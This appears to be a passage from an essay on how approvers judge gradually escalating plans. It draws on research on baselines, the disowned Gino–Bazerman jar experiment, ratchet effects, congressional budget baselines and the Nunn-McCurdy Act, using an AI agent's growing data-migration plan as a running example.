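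The finding by Baucells and colleagues is more encouraging. If the original plan always kept one-fifth of the weight and the latest version had the rest, the gap would widen with every step, and she would notice at the fourth loss. The one-fifth weight is an invented figure, and both teams studied share prices, not a long series of small requests. But the calculation shows that if the starting point keeps some permanent weight, people would notice a long enough series of small losses.

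### How quickly people stop remarking on change

Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied attention to weather outside the laboratory in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, using 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they compared the number of posts about weather with that week's temperature and with the county's temperatures over the previous 15 years. They defined an unusual temperature as a departure from the local average for the same week in 1981–1990.

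People posted more about the weather when a cold week was unusually cold or a hot, humid week was unusually hot. But the effect faded where the same unusual temperatures recurred year after year. After about five years of unusual cold, people no longer remarked on it. Comments on unusual heat faded even faster, although the estimates for heat are less precise. By one estimate, people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, and years two to four count most.

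To test whether people had stopped commenting because the temperatures no longer bothered them, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, even after five to ten years of exposure. The researchers concluded that people had come to expect the temperatures without suffering any less from them.

They then applied the moving baseline to climate projections that assume high emissions. The United States becomes far hotter over the century relative to 1981–2010, but the average year is only slightly warmer than what people would be used to by then, and about one year in four is cooler.

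These posts show what people think is worth saying, not necessarily what they remember. Someone may know that winters have changed but be tired of saying so. The study also covers only average temperatures, and Moore and colleagues suggest that people may not get used to storms or floods as easily. Still, the result is a reason not to infer too much from silence. An approver who stops questioning access requests after the first few may have grown used to them, even though each one is as risky as before.

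The weather study and the share-price experiments seem to conflict on whether people keep the starting point as a baseline. The first price had a lasting influence on the students, while weather from more than eight years ago was no longer part of people's baseline. One possible reason is that buying a share, unlike experiencing weather, is a definite event with a number attached. The first approval of a plan is more like the purchase, so an approver who chose the original figure herself may be more likely to keep using it as a baseline than people are with old weather. However, her successor first deals with the plan at the handover, so his equivalent of the first price is the amended figure. None of these studies involved approving anything, as experiments on judging other people's conduct have.

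### Whether a display can restore awareness

If people overlook gradual change because each step is small, a different display might make it easier to see. Liu, Snell and colleagues, in *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, showed people 80 years of winter data from a fictional town. One group saw a graph of the average winter temperature. The other saw a graph showing only whether the lake had frozen each year. The researchers made the trend equally strong in both graphs.

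People who saw the lake graph rated the effect of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw the temperature graph. The published version, *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change* (2025), reports the difference as 0.40 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). The lake group even thought the temperature had changed more, although only the other group had seen any temperatures. Adding a trend line to the temperature graph did not remove the difference. In another experiment, which used records from five real lakes, the ratings were 7.8 and 6.7.

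Liu and colleagues think that part of the explanation is an illusion of sudden change. They had generated the data with a steady trend and no sudden break, but in another group of participants, 73% of those shown a lake graph said they saw a point where the pattern clearly changed, compared with 56% of those shown a temperature graph. People who saw such a break also rated the effect of climate change higher. A statistical model for detecting breaks produced a similar error, because a gradual rise in temperature could pass as ordinary variation, while a run of frozen winters followed by a run of unfrozen ones looked like a sudden change. Emotion may also have contributed, since a lake where nobody can skate is sadder than a warmer average. When the researchers replaced "froze" and "did not freeze" with "below 29°F" and "above 29°F", the wording made a difference only where the trend was unclear.

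Both groups saw the whole record, including its beginning, in one sitting. The study shows that the form of a display can make a visible change seem larger. It does not show that a display can remind people of a starting point they lost sight of while living through the change. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that people usually experience climate change a little at a time. An approver who receives ten requests over several weeks also sees the plan change gradually.

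A similar display for the customer-records plan might show only whether the cost was within $15,000, a limit fixed at the first approval. It would read "within" for the first five amendments and "over" from the sixth, when the cost reaches about $15,900. The head of operations would then have a clear signal, even though the request itself showed only another 8% increase. But she would see the same "over" at $21,600, with no sign of how much further the cost had risen. She might also blame the sixth amendment for the overrun, although each of the five before it had added almost as much.

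## Are approvers more lenient when change is gradual?

The studies of share prices and weather deal with whether people notice a change, but an approver also has to decide whether to allow it. Suppose the head of operations would refuse a single amendment that took the customer-records plan from $10,000 to $21,600. She might still accept the same plan after ten small increases. The experiment most directly suggesting this is in *When misconduct goes unnoticed* (Gino and Bazerman, 2009), which reported that people accept inflated figures more readily when the inflation builds up slowly. Bazerman no longer stands by that paper, and the evidence from other researchers is thin.

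### The jar experiment

Gino and Bazerman imagine an accountant who audits a large corporation. In one version, the corporation's accounts are honest for three years and break the law in places in the fourth. In the other, the corporation stretches the rules a little further each year and reaches the same point in the fourth. They expected the accountant to sign off on the fourth year's accounts more readily in the second case, because people judge what comes next against what they accepted before. In effect, the accountant would be making a current-state comparison without having decided to.

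To test this, they replaced the accounts with photographs of a jar of pennies. In Study 1, 76 people, most of them students, first saw three jars and learned how much each held. They next guessed the contents of 16 jars, and then acted as approvers. In each approval round, a participant saw a jar and an estimate of its contents. To accept the estimate, she had to sign a statement that she honestly believed it was accurate to within 10%.

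The test took place in the first 16 approval rounds, when the jar always held about $10 and the estimates came from the experimenters, though participants did not know this. For half the participants, the estimates were accurate for ten rounds and jumped to about $14 in round 11. For the other half, the estimates rose by about 40 cents a round and also reached about $14 in round 11. From then until round 16, both groups saw identical estimates, all about 40% too high.

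Approvers earned 4% of every estimate they accepted and nothing for refusing one. A computer checked one estimate in ten at random, and approvers lost $5 if they had accepted a checked estimate that was off by more than 10%. Gino and Bazerman wanted these incentives to imitate those of auditors, who have a financial reason to please their clients but face a heavy penalty if caught passing false accounts.

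At these rates, an approver could make a small profit on average by accepting the highest estimates, even knowing they were false. Accepting $14 earned 56 cents, while a one-in-ten chance of losing $5 cost 50 cents on average, leaving a gain of about 6 cents. Accepting a false estimate below $12.50 lost money on average. An approver in the gradual group who knew the estimates were false and cared only about money would therefore have refused them in rounds 4 to 7 and accepted them from round 8.

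In rounds 11 to 16, the gradual group accepted 52% of the estimates and the abrupt group accepted 24%. Both groups had the same pay, so pay alone cannot explain the difference. But this result does not show whether the gradual group believed the estimates or felt more comfortable profiting from them. The later studies were designed to distinguish between these explanations.

| Study | People | What approvers earned money for | Accepted after gradual change | Accepted after abrupt change |
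|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 76 | accepting estimates | 52% | 24% |
| 2 (rounds 11 and 12 only) | 74 | accepting estimates | 43% | 12% |
| 3, with incentives | 73 | accepting estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3, without incentives | 75 | taking part (a flat fee) | 31% | 16% |
| 4 | 65 | judging correctly | 19% | 3% |

In Study 2, participants stopped approving after round 12 and estimated the next four jars themselves, earning money only if they were within 10% of the true value. The average guess was $11.14 in the gradual group and $10.23 in the abrupt group. The rising estimates seem to have changed what people believed, but not by enough to justify approving $14, which is 26% more than $11.14. Gino and Bazerman suggest that people may think it less wrong to approve a false figure than to produce one.

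Study 3 removed the reward for accepting, and a gap of 15 percentage points remained. Gino and Bazerman also looked for signs that people were unaware of what they were doing. The gradual group decided faster, in 5.6 seconds on average against 7.4. When participants completed 12 word fragments, such as one beginning with "ch" that could become "cheat" or "chime", the gradual group wrote fewer words connected with misconduct (0.96 on average, against 1.34). Gino and Bazerman concluded that people are partly unaware of gradual change. However, the surprise of a sudden jump could by itself slow people down and make them think of cheating.

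Study 4 is the clearest test of judgment, because approvers earned $1 for each correct decision and had nothing to gain by accepting a false estimate. The gap was 16 points, but it depended on a few people. In the last round, about 8 of the 32 people in the gradual group accepted the estimate, compared with about 2 of the 33 in the abrupt group. The overall statistical test also treated the 390 judgments as independent, although 65 people made six each. Judgments by the same person tend to be similar, so the test overstated how certain the result was.

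Even if the data are sound, the abrupt group may have refused more often because it had learned more about the jars, rather than because a sudden change made it stricter. It saw ten accurate estimates beside ten jars, which is good practice in recognising $10 in pennies. The gradual group saw only three estimates within 10% of the truth.

In Study 1, the gradual group's acceptance rate also jumped oddly, from 26% in round 11 to 61% in round 12, although the estimate was almost the same in both rounds. The abrupt group had just seen a sudden, large change in round 11, but the gradual group had seen only another 40-cent step. Studies 2 and 3 show the same jump. Gino and Bazerman suggest that participants may have become less sensitive to repeated violations, but by then the gradual group had seen seven rounds of estimates that were more than 10% too high. The published tables begin at round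 11, so readers cannot see how the group responded to those rounds.

An approver in this experiment could judge an estimate by the jar in front of her, without comparing it with any earlier estimate, so her task was closer to the whole-plan test than to either of the two comparisons. If the effect were real, it would mean that earlier versions can influence even an approver who is supposed to judge the latest one on its own.

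### Whether the result still stands

In February 2025, Bazerman posted a statement on Many Co-Authors, a website where Gino's co-authors record who collected the data for their joint papers and who has it. He had taken part in a direct replication of "a representative study" from the 2009 paper, and it did not confirm the original result. He wrote that he had lost faith in the paper's claims and no longer stood by them. He does not say which of the four studies the team repeated, how many people took part or what the acceptance rates were, so the replication may have found no difference at all or one too small or uncertain to count as confirmation.

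The original figures are also hard to check. According to the same record, Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies. Bazerman, her only co-author, has never had the raw data and lacks the data needed to reproduce the published results.

Amabile, Kaplan and Cole (2023) investigated, for Harvard, papers by Gino other than the jar paper. They concluded in *Final Report of Investigation Committee Concerning Allegations against Professor Francesca Gino* that she had committed research misconduct in four of them. Gino maintains her innocence, as Bazerman (2025) notes in *Inside an Academic Scandal*, and argues in *Out of Scope* that three of the papers at issue were too old for Harvard to investigate under its own six-year rule.

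Two other papers by Gino and Bazerman are easy to confuse with the jar study. One, from 2012, claimed that people report more honestly if they sign a form at the top instead of the bottom. FORRT's *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient and decreases dishonest self-reports*, an entry in a database of replications, lists that paper as retracted and records a failed replication. The other, from 2010, was about how a decision's outcome affects whether people judge it ethical. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* did not reproduce its result, and Bazerman has withdrawn his support for that paper too.

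A direct replication did not confirm the jar experiment, one of its two authors has disowned it, and he cannot check the original data. These are reasons not to rely on the experiment, but none of this establishes that anyone altered the data.

### Other studies of people judging others

Students looking at jars may behave differently from people whose job is to check figures. Rose, Rose and colleagues (2020) studied both sides of financial reporting in *Why Financial Executives Do Bad Things*. In their first study, practising financial controllers and executive MBA students decided whether to misreport a company's earnings, some after first deciding whether to break a minor, harmless rule. The participants were willing to misreport when the chief financial officer was kind to employees and relaxed about earnings, whether or not the minor violation had come first.

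In the second study, auditors evaluated the executives' decisions under the same conditions. Their evaluations did not depend on whether a minor violation had come first. They saw a higher risk of fraud when the chief financial officer set a negative tone, but a negative tone had not helped the executives move from minor violations to misreporting, so the auditors may have been watching for the wrong warning sign.

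The auditors' result is evidence against the idea that professional checkers are more lenient toward misconduct that starts small. But the auditors judged a written case in one sitting, in which one minor violation was followed by a serious one. That is not much like reviewing ten amendments, each slightly larger than the last, and it gave the auditors little time to get used to the violations.

Standards can also move because the mix of cases changes. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), Levari and colleagues asked people to pick out the blue dots from a series that ran from purple to blue. When blue dots became rare, people began to call some purple dots blue. When threatening faces became rare, people saw neutral faces as threatening, and when unethical research proposals became rare, they rejected harmless ones. The effect persisted when the researchers warned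 participants about it and paid them to resist it.

This suggests that an approver who receives fewer and fewer bad requests will become stricter about the rest. If the same process works in reverse, an approver who receives more and more excessive requests will come to regard fewer of them as excessive. She would then become more lenient as a plan deteriorated, but not for the reason Gino and Bazerman proposed. Her standard would depend on the range of requests she had seen, not on the size of the latest step. An agent could also shift her standard accidentally by sending many trivial or large requests.

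### Studies of people's own conduct

Another group of experiments tests whether people become more dishonest when temptation grows slowly. Writers often cite these experiments alongside the jar study, but gradually breaking a rule is different from watching someone else do it. The first jar studies involved both, because approvers could earn money by signing something they did not believe.

Welsh and colleagues (2015), in *The Slippery Slope*, found that people behaved less ethically over a series of gradually increasing indiscretions. They attribute this to moral disengagement, in which people persuade themselves that their usual standards do not apply. *The Slippery-Slope Effect*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes one of their experiments, in which 73 students solved maths problems for money. One group earned $2.50 for each correct answer in every round. Another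 earned nothing for two rounds and $2.50 in the third. For a third group, the payment started at $0.25 and rose each round. Students cheated about twice as much when the payment rose gradually.

*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025), which reports six experiments on repeated opportunities to be dishonest, also lists gradual change among the factors that may encourage moral disengagement. But it cites Welsh and colleagues for that point, so it does not add an independent test.

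Köbis and colleagues (2017), in *The Road to Bribery and Corruption*, found the opposite in four experiments. People were more likely to commit severe corruption when they could do so immediately than after engaging in minor corruption. Jacobs, in *We Don’t Gradually Glide Into Corrupt Behavior*, describes the setting as a five-round auction game. The size of the payoffs did not account for the difference.

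The two sets of experiments made different things gradual. In the maths experiment, the reward for cheating rose while the act stayed the same, so a student who had cheated for 25 cents only had to do it again for more money. In the bribery experiments, the act got worse, and people who took the gradual route had to behave corruptly more than once to reach the severe offence. In the Association for Psychological Science's *When a “Golden Opportunity” to Bribe Arises, It’s Hard to Pass Up*, Köbis suggests that when decisions follow one another quickly, people may prefer taking the benefit once to being corrupt repeatedly. He claims only that corruption does not always develop gradually.

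Confessions are poor evidence on this question because someone explaining his own misconduct has a reason to describe it as a series of small steps. Bazerman's book describes the case of Diederik Stapel, a Dutch psychologist who admitted to fabricating data. Stapel said he began by making weak results look better, then changed individual numbers, and later invented whole experiments. Bazerman warns that this slippery-slope account comes from an admitted fraudster, and that people close to the case have told him there is evidence that the fraud began earlier than Stapel claims.

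### What these experiments allow us to say about approvers

The direct replication of the jar experiment did not confirm the original result, and the auditors did not react to an earlier minor violation. The experiment is therefore not good evidence that approvers are twice as lenient when change is gradual, or that they fail to notice the change. There is currently no reliable estimate of how much more lenient approvers are when change is gradual, if they are more lenient at all.

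These studies also can't rule out that gradual change makes approvers more lenient, because none of them asked people to approve amendments to a plan over several weeks, with a reason given for each. They mostly dealt with misconduct, whereas an AI agent that needs access to another billing system may be making a proper request. In the jar experiment, accepting $14 was always a mistake because the jar held $10. But a head of operations who accepts a $21,600 plan more readily after ten amendments may have good reason to, because she has heard an explanation for each one, had a chance to question it and seen whether the earlier changes worked.

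An approver can approve too much even if she never becomes more lenient. If she always allows increases of up to 8% per amendment, the cost can still more than double after enough amendments. The case for showing her the original figure therefore does not depend on the jar experiment.

An experiment could test whether showing her the figure would change her decision. Researchers could ask two groups of approvers to judge the same total change, one as ten successive amendments and the other as a single large one, and show half of each group the original plan beside each request. If the gradual group was more lenient only when it could not see the original, adding the original to the request form would solve much of the problem. If it was more lenient either way, approvers would need something stronger than a reminder, such as a fixed limit on total change or a review by someone who had not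 approved the earlier steps.

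## Why do increases become the new minimum?

The head of operations can approve amendments that shrink the plan as well as ones that expand it. If the billing system turns out to hold nothing useful, she can withdraw the agent's access to it and take the money back. But increases often outlast the reasons for them. Economists call this a ratchet effect, after the toothed wheel that turns in only one direction.

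### The two parts of a ratchet

A ratchet effect occurs only if the approver updates the baseline after each change and people undo changes in one direction less readily than in the other.

Comparing each proposal with the latest budget does not by itself produce a ratchet. Suppose an approver makes this comparison for 100 proposals, each equally likely to raise or lower a large budget by $1,000. If she accepts them all, the budget ends, on average, where it began. If she accepts every increase but only half the reductions, because someone always objects to losing money they already have, then on average 50 increases and 25 reductions go through, and the budget grows by $25,000.

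Reluctance to reverse increases is also not enough on its own to make them the new minimum. If each increase is a temporary exception to a fixed baseline, it ends on its expiry date unless someone renews it, so nobody has to approve a reduction.

### Governments after a crisis

The economic historian Robert Higgs used the ratchet to explain why the United States government grew so much in the twentieth century. His evidence came mainly from the two world wars and the Great Depression. According to the Independent Institute's summary of his 1987 book, *Crisis and Leviathan*, each crisis weakened the traditional barriers to government growth and had effects that lasted long after it ended.

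The government gave up much, but not all, of what it had taken on in wartime. Econlib's *Government Growth* explains that wartime powers survived in statutes, administrative decisions and court rulings. New York City's rent controls, for example, date from the Second World War.

*Extensions and Expansions of the Ratchet Effect* (Hall and Yonk, 2025) says Higgs's explanation combines crisis, ideology and the constraints on government. In his account, a crisis updates the baseline by changing what people think the government should do, so fewer of them press for a full return to the earlier position. Laws that outlast the crisis make reversal harder, because a legislature has to act to repeal them but can keep them by doing nothing.

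The economist Tyler Cowen, quoted in Econlib (2014), makes the main criticism. Sweden avoided both world wars and had a fairly mild depression in the 1930s, but its government is among the largest in the developed world relative to its economy. Many Western governments were also growing before the First World War. Cowen thinks most kinds of government growth would probably have happened without war. He adds that the ratchet was much stronger in the twentieth century than before, which suggests that a crisis alone does not produce a ratchet.

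Sweden's history shows that a government can become large without a major crisis, but not that the American government returned to its old size and powers after each war. Higgs's ratchet therefore explains how particular emergency powers survived more convincingly than it explains the overall size of government.

### Why good performers hold back

A moving baseline can also change how people behave before the next decision. In the Soviet Union, a factory that met or exceeded its target received a higher one in later years, which gave its manager less reason to do well. Bhaskar (2014) calls this one of the earliest problems noted in modern incentive theory. The planners had a good reason for raising targets. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole (1983) point out in *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* that a firm generally knows more than the planner about what it can produce,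 and that a good year reveals some of that knowledge.

*The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman, 1980) models the manager's choice over many years. A simplified version shows how much of the incentive disappears. The manager earns a bonus of b for every unit above the target and loses b for every unit below it. Each year, the planner moves the target toward the result by a fraction k of the gap between them. The interest rate is r.

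Suppose the manager produces one extra unit in a single year and then returns to her usual output. She earns b at once. Next year's target is k higher, which costs her bk. In the following years, the target moves back towards its old level, so each loss is (1 − k) times the one before. In today's money, the losses add up to

bk/(1 + r) + bk(1 − k)/(1 + r)² + … = b·k/(r + k)

Subtracting this from b leaves the true value of the bonus:

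b·r/(r + k)

If the bonus is $10, k is one-half and the interest rate is 5%, the manager gains $10 this year and then loses $5, $2.50, $1.25 and so on. These losses eventually add up to $10, so she benefits only from having the money early, which is worth 91 cents. If she needs at least $3 to make the extra effort worthwhile, the $10 bonus will not persuade her.

A manager who may leave has less to lose from higher targets. With a 20% chance of leaving each year, the same bonus is worth about $3.85 to her, assuming she doesn't care what happens to her successor.

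In this model, the target falls after a bad year as readily as it rises after a good one, so it has only the first part of the ratchet defined above. Updating alone is enough to make the manager hold back. If the target could rise but never fall, one extra unit would cost her $5 in every later year. At 5% interest, those losses have a present value of $100, so the extra unit would leave her $90 worse off overall.

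Real organisations differ in how much they adjust targets. The magazine Strategic Finance describes a study of banks by Bol and Lill. New targets moved about 60% of the way from the last target to the last result where trust between managers and supervisors was low, and about 27% where it was high. If these banks had followed the simplified model at 5% interest, a $10 bonus would have been worth 77 cents with low trust and $1.56 with high trust.

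Soviet managers got around the problem by producing more than they reported, then storing the surplus or selling it unofficially, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*. During the reforms of the 1980s, policymakers lengthened the plan period to five years to relieve the pressure. Workers in experiments also hold back. *Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) found a substantial effect without competition in the labour market, but competition nearly eliminated it.

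Not every moving target has this result. *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies* (Bain, Miller and colleagues) studied a scheme that paid a fixed bonus for reaching the target and more for exceeding it, and showed that managers would understate their capacity only under certain conditions. *The Ratchet Effect* (Matejka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer, 2020) used nine annual surveys of managers and executives to show that targets rose after good results, but managers found the next year's target easier, especially where their superiors could make credible long-term commitments. A higher target need not punish good performance if it rises by less than the manager expects her results to improve.

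Someone who approves plans can create the same problem. If she cuts each new budget by whatever the last project left unspent, people will learn to spend their whole budget.

### Last year's budget as the base

In the 1960s, the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky described how public budgeting depended on a base. Officials and legislators expected existing programmes to continue at roughly their current level, and concentrated on the proposed increase or decrease. This saved them from reopening every old argument each year, but left most of the budget unexamined.

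If an agency starts with $100 million and receives 5% more each year, its budget is about $163 million after the tenth increase. Legislators who discuss only that increase examine less than $8 million, or about 5% of the total. They may also find the budget harder to cut than to raise, because the people who depend on a programme have a strong reason to defend it, while each taxpayer would save very little if it were cut.

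Zero-base budgeting is the whole-plan test applied to public spending. Officials have to justify every programme in full, including those that nobody has proposed to change. In the spring of 1962, the US Department of Agriculture set aside its usual methods and tried to evaluate all its programmes at once, to find those that continued only through inertia. Wildavsky and a colleague studied the exercise and concluded that it had taken a great deal of staff time and changed very few spending decisions.

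This one failed attempt shows that testing a whole plan can be expensive and still leave the plan almost unchanged. It does not show that all the old programmes deserved their money. A department may keep a poor programme because the law requires it or because Congress supports it, and a better review will not change either.

The federal government tried zero-base budgeting again in the late 1970s, on a much larger scale. *An Evaluation of the Initial Year of Zero-Base Budgeting* covered ten departments and six agencies, which together had 74% of a $560 billion budget. The Reagan administration abandoned the system in 1981.

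### The 2025 tax law

The choice of baseline can matter even when everyone agrees on what a law does. In 2017, Congress cut taxes but set many of the cuts to expire at the end of 2025. In 2025, Republicans proposed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which would make most of them permanent. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which estimates the cost of legislation, had to compare the bill with what would happen without it.

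Extending the 2017 tax cuts costs money under a *current-law* baseline, in which they expire as the law provides, but nothing under a *current-policy* baseline, in which they continue. The Congressional Budget Office's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of an Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute* (2025) used the current-policy baseline for the Senate.

The current-law baseline resembles an original-baseline comparison because the expiry dates were part of what Congress approved in 2017. The match is not exact, since current law also includes laws enacted after 2017. The current-policy baseline resembles a current-state comparison because it starts from the taxes people were already paying.

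The table gives the Congressional Budget Office's (CBO) estimates of the effect on deficits over ten years. The figures for the finance section come from CBO's *Estimated Budgetary Effects of Title VII, Finance* (2025), those for the whole Senate bill from Bloomberg Government's *Tax Bill Would Add $3.3 Trillion to US Deficits, CBO Says* (2025), and those for the final law from the Washington Examiner's *CBO says ‘big, beautiful bill’ will add $3.4 trillion to deficits*.

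| Version | Current-law baseline | Current-policy baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Finance section of the Senate bill | adds nearly $3.5 trillion | saves $0.3 trillion |
| Whole Senate bill | adds nearly $3.3 trillion | saves $508 billion |
| Law as enacted | adds $3.4 trillion | saves $366 billion |

The two estimates for the enacted law differ by almost $3.8 trillion, though the government would collect the same taxes and borrow the same amount under either.

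The choice also affected whether the bill complied with the Senate's rules. A bill of this kind can pass with a simple majority only if it stays within certain limits on deficits. Senator Jeff Merkley asked CBO whether the finance section would add more than $1.5 trillion to deficits over the period and whether it would increase them after 2034. The answer to both questions was yes against CBO's usual baseline and no against the Senate's. The chairman of the Senate Budget Committee, who supported the bill, had made the adjustments that produced the Senate's baseline.

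Russ Vought, the White House budget director, defended the current-policy approach. He accused fiscal watchdogs of misleading the public by not assuming that current tax law would continue, the Daily Caller News Foundation reported. A family whose tax rate stays the same is indeed unlikely to feel it has received a tax cut. In *CBO Score Shows Senate OBBBA Adds Over $3.9 Trillion to Debt*, however, the Committee for Responsible Federal Budget argues that current law is the more appropriate baseline. It reaches its higher figure by including interest.

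When lawmakers use the current-policy baseline to extend a temporary measure, the official estimates can omit the cost of the extension. Suppose Congress approves a tax cut for eight years at $100 billion a year, for a total of $800 billion. It then extends the cut for another ten years and counts the extension as free. The cut costs $1.8 trillion over the 18 years, but the two official estimates add up to only $800 billion. The first estimate left out the later years because the cut was due to expire, and the second counted no new cost because its baseline already assumed the cut would continue.

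Congress could do this again. The 2025 law includes tax breaks for tips and overtime pay that expire in 2028. The Bipartisan Policy Center projects that making such temporary breaks permanent would add $1.5 trillion to deficits. If Congress used a current-policy baseline in 2028, extending them would appear to cost nothing.

### Splitting and padding

People who propose plans can adapt to whichever comparison the approver uses. Suppose the company in the customer-records example hires a contractor to run the agent, and he knows from the start that the job will cost $21,600. If the head of operations accepts any amendment that adds no more than 10% to the latest version, the contractor can propose a $10,000 plan and reach the full amount by splitting the increase into nine amendments. The rule also rewards a low first estimate, because a cheap plan is easier to get approved and the contractor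 can add the rest later.

The person proposing the amendments can make later ones harder to refuse by moving half the records early, so that stopping would leave the records split across two databases. This tactic can also work when the approver judges the whole plan instead of each amendment, if the approver considers the problems that stopping would create.

If the head of operations instead refuses anything more than 25% above the original plan, splitting an increase into smaller requests no longer helps. The contractor can respond by padding the first plan. If he starts by requesting $17,280, he can later go up to $21,600. He might also ask for access to all 9 systems on the first day, although the agent will not need most of them for weeks. That would create a security risk that the company could have avoided by granting access in stages. The contractor has less reason to pad the plan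 if he expects it to be re-baselined later, as managers of defence programmes sometimes can.

An honest plan can include a reserve for extra cost. The engineers in charge of a bridge, for example, may not know how deep the foundations must go. The approver can judge the reserve and ask what would justify spending it, as long as the contractor states it openly instead of hiding it by padding the other figures.

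Applying both limits would stop the contractor from gaining by splitting, but he could still pad. One answer is to reward him for an accurate first figure. A Soviet bonus reform in the 1970s attempted this by letting the bonus depend on the target as well as the result. Suppose a manager chooses her own target and earns $6 for each unit in it. She earns another $4 for each unit she produces above the target and loses $9 for each unit she falls short. If she expects to produce 100 units, honesty pays best:

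| Target she names | Bonus for the target | Adjustment for the result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | $540 | +$40 | $580 |
| 100 | $600 | $0 | $600 |
| 110 | $660 | −$90 | $570 |

The scheme works because the manager earns a larger bonus for a unit of output if she promises it in advance than if she produces it without having promised it, and she loses more by failing to deliver a promised unit than she gained by promising it. But if the planners use her honest answer to reduce her bonus for the same output next year, she again has a reason to name a lower figure.

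## Which comparison do existing laws require?

Legislators, regulators and judges have chosen different points of comparison, partly because they were trying to prevent different things, such as hidden overruns, unsafe implants and the extinction of salmon. People working under each rule have found ways around it.

### Weapons programmes

In the early 1980s, the costs of the Black Hawk helicopter, the Patriot missile system and other American weapons rose far above their estimates. Congress responded in 1982 with the Nunn-McCurdy Act, which requires the Department of Defense to notify Congress when a major programme's cost per unit rises too far above a baseline. Representative David McCurdy, a sponsor of the act, expected the prospect of a bad reaction to make senior officials ask whether a programme was still worth continuing at its new cost, so that a large enough departure from the baseline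 would prompt a whole-plan test.

The Congressional Research Service's *The Nunn-McCurdy Act* traces how the baseline has changed since then. At first, officials compared a programme's costs with those in its report for the previous fiscal year, or in its first report if that was later. The lower limit for cost growth was 15%, so a programme's costs could rise by 14% every year and almost double in five years without a breach. In 1994, Congress switched to a baseline estimate that the department prepares before each major milestone.

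Programmes could still avoid a breach by re-baselining shortly before they reached 15%. According to the Department of Defense, Congress changed the law again to stop this. A House committee report accused the department of having "improperly avoided reporting requirements" in this way. Wifcon, a website on federal contracting, reproduces the report and the text of the change. The House wanted to use only the original baseline. House and Senate negotiators instead kept the current baseline and added the original, with higher limits. These limits became law in the defence act for fiscal 2006.

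| Type of breach | Increase over the current baseline | Increase over the original baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Significant | at least 15% | at least 30% |
| Critical | at least 25% | at least 50% |

Exceeding either limit in a given row is enough. The current baseline here is the latest estimate that officials have formally adopted, which may predate the last several changes to the plan.

Suppose an aircraft's unit cost starts at $100 million and rises by 14% three times, with a new baseline after each rise. Under the old rule, none of the rises is a breach. Under the new one, the second rise brings the cost to $129.96 million, just short of the limit of 30% above the original baseline, and the third brings it to about $148 million, a significant breach. Re-baselining therefore still gives a programme some room, but only up to that limit. If the same limits applied to the customer-records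 example, none of the ten amendments would breach the 15% limit, but measured against the original, the plan would be in significant breach at the fourth amendment and critical breach at the sixth.

Congress also allows the department to replace the original baseline only after a critical breach, and the department has to notify Congress and give its reasons.

Some programmes were already more than 50% above their original baselines when the law took effect. For these programmes, Congress treated the current baseline as the original one, so the earlier growth no longer counted towards a breach. Later reports still had to disclose that growth by showing the first estimate beside the one that replaced it.

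Global Hawk, a large unmanned surveillance aircraft, shows why the choice mattered. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Resetting the Baseline* reports that both Global Hawk and the F-22A fighter had exceeded their original baselines by more than 50%, but the reset meant that this did not put either in breach. Global Hawk was in breach anyway because it had also exceeded its current baseline by more than 25%. It breached the limits three times between 1997 and 2009, and the Congressional Research Service lists another breach in 2010. The Department of Defense blamed changes in what it required of the aircraft since the baseline was set. The reset had not solved the problem that kept raising Global Hawk's cost.

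The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009 in *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011). Of these, 39 were critical. The breaches involved 47 of the 134 major programmes, and 18 programmes breached more than once. In the reports for 2005, the first to use the new rule, 13 of the 17 breaches were against the original baseline. The Congressional Research Service reports that 11 programmes went from no breach to a significant one because of the change in the law. The change let Congress see more of the increase in their costs, which had not suddenly risen.

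### What happens after a breach

The department only has to report a significant breach to Congress. Since 2009, a critical breach has required the Secretary of Defense to end the programme unless he certifies that it is essential to national security, that no cheaper alternative would meet the need and that the new cost estimate is reasonable. He must also certify that the programme matters more than the programmes whose funding would be cut to pay for it, and that its managers can control its costs. If the programme continues, the department has to restructure it, withdraw its latest milestone approval and approve it again.

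Under the law, the two comparisons therefore determine when the whole-plan test applies. This avoids the work of justifying every programme from scratch each year, which the Department of Agriculture could not manage in 1962.

Even so, officials seldom cancel a programme. GAO found that, of the 18 programmes that breached more than once, the department had not recertified only one after a critical breach, the Armed Reconnaissance Helicopter. Timing may be part of the reason, since nearly 40% of the breaches came after the decision to start production, when there are fewer ways to restructure a programme. Reviewers at that stage also have to consider money already spent and equipment already built, as the head of operations would if half her records had already been moved.

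Breaches have become less common. The Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025) reports an average of 2.4 a year over the ten years from 2012, down from about 5.7 a year over the 13 years from 1997. The decline is weak evidence that the law controls costs. In its earlier report, the Congressional Research Service noted that few analysts credited the Act for the slower cost growth. It suggested tighter budgets, fewer new programmes and better cost estimates among the possible causes of the fall in breaches. Costs have also kept growing. Military Times' *Pentagon’s top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026) reports that 46 of the 72 programmes in GAO's 2026 review had increases totalling $122 billion, while 16 had decreases totalling $47 billion.

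### What the weapons law measures

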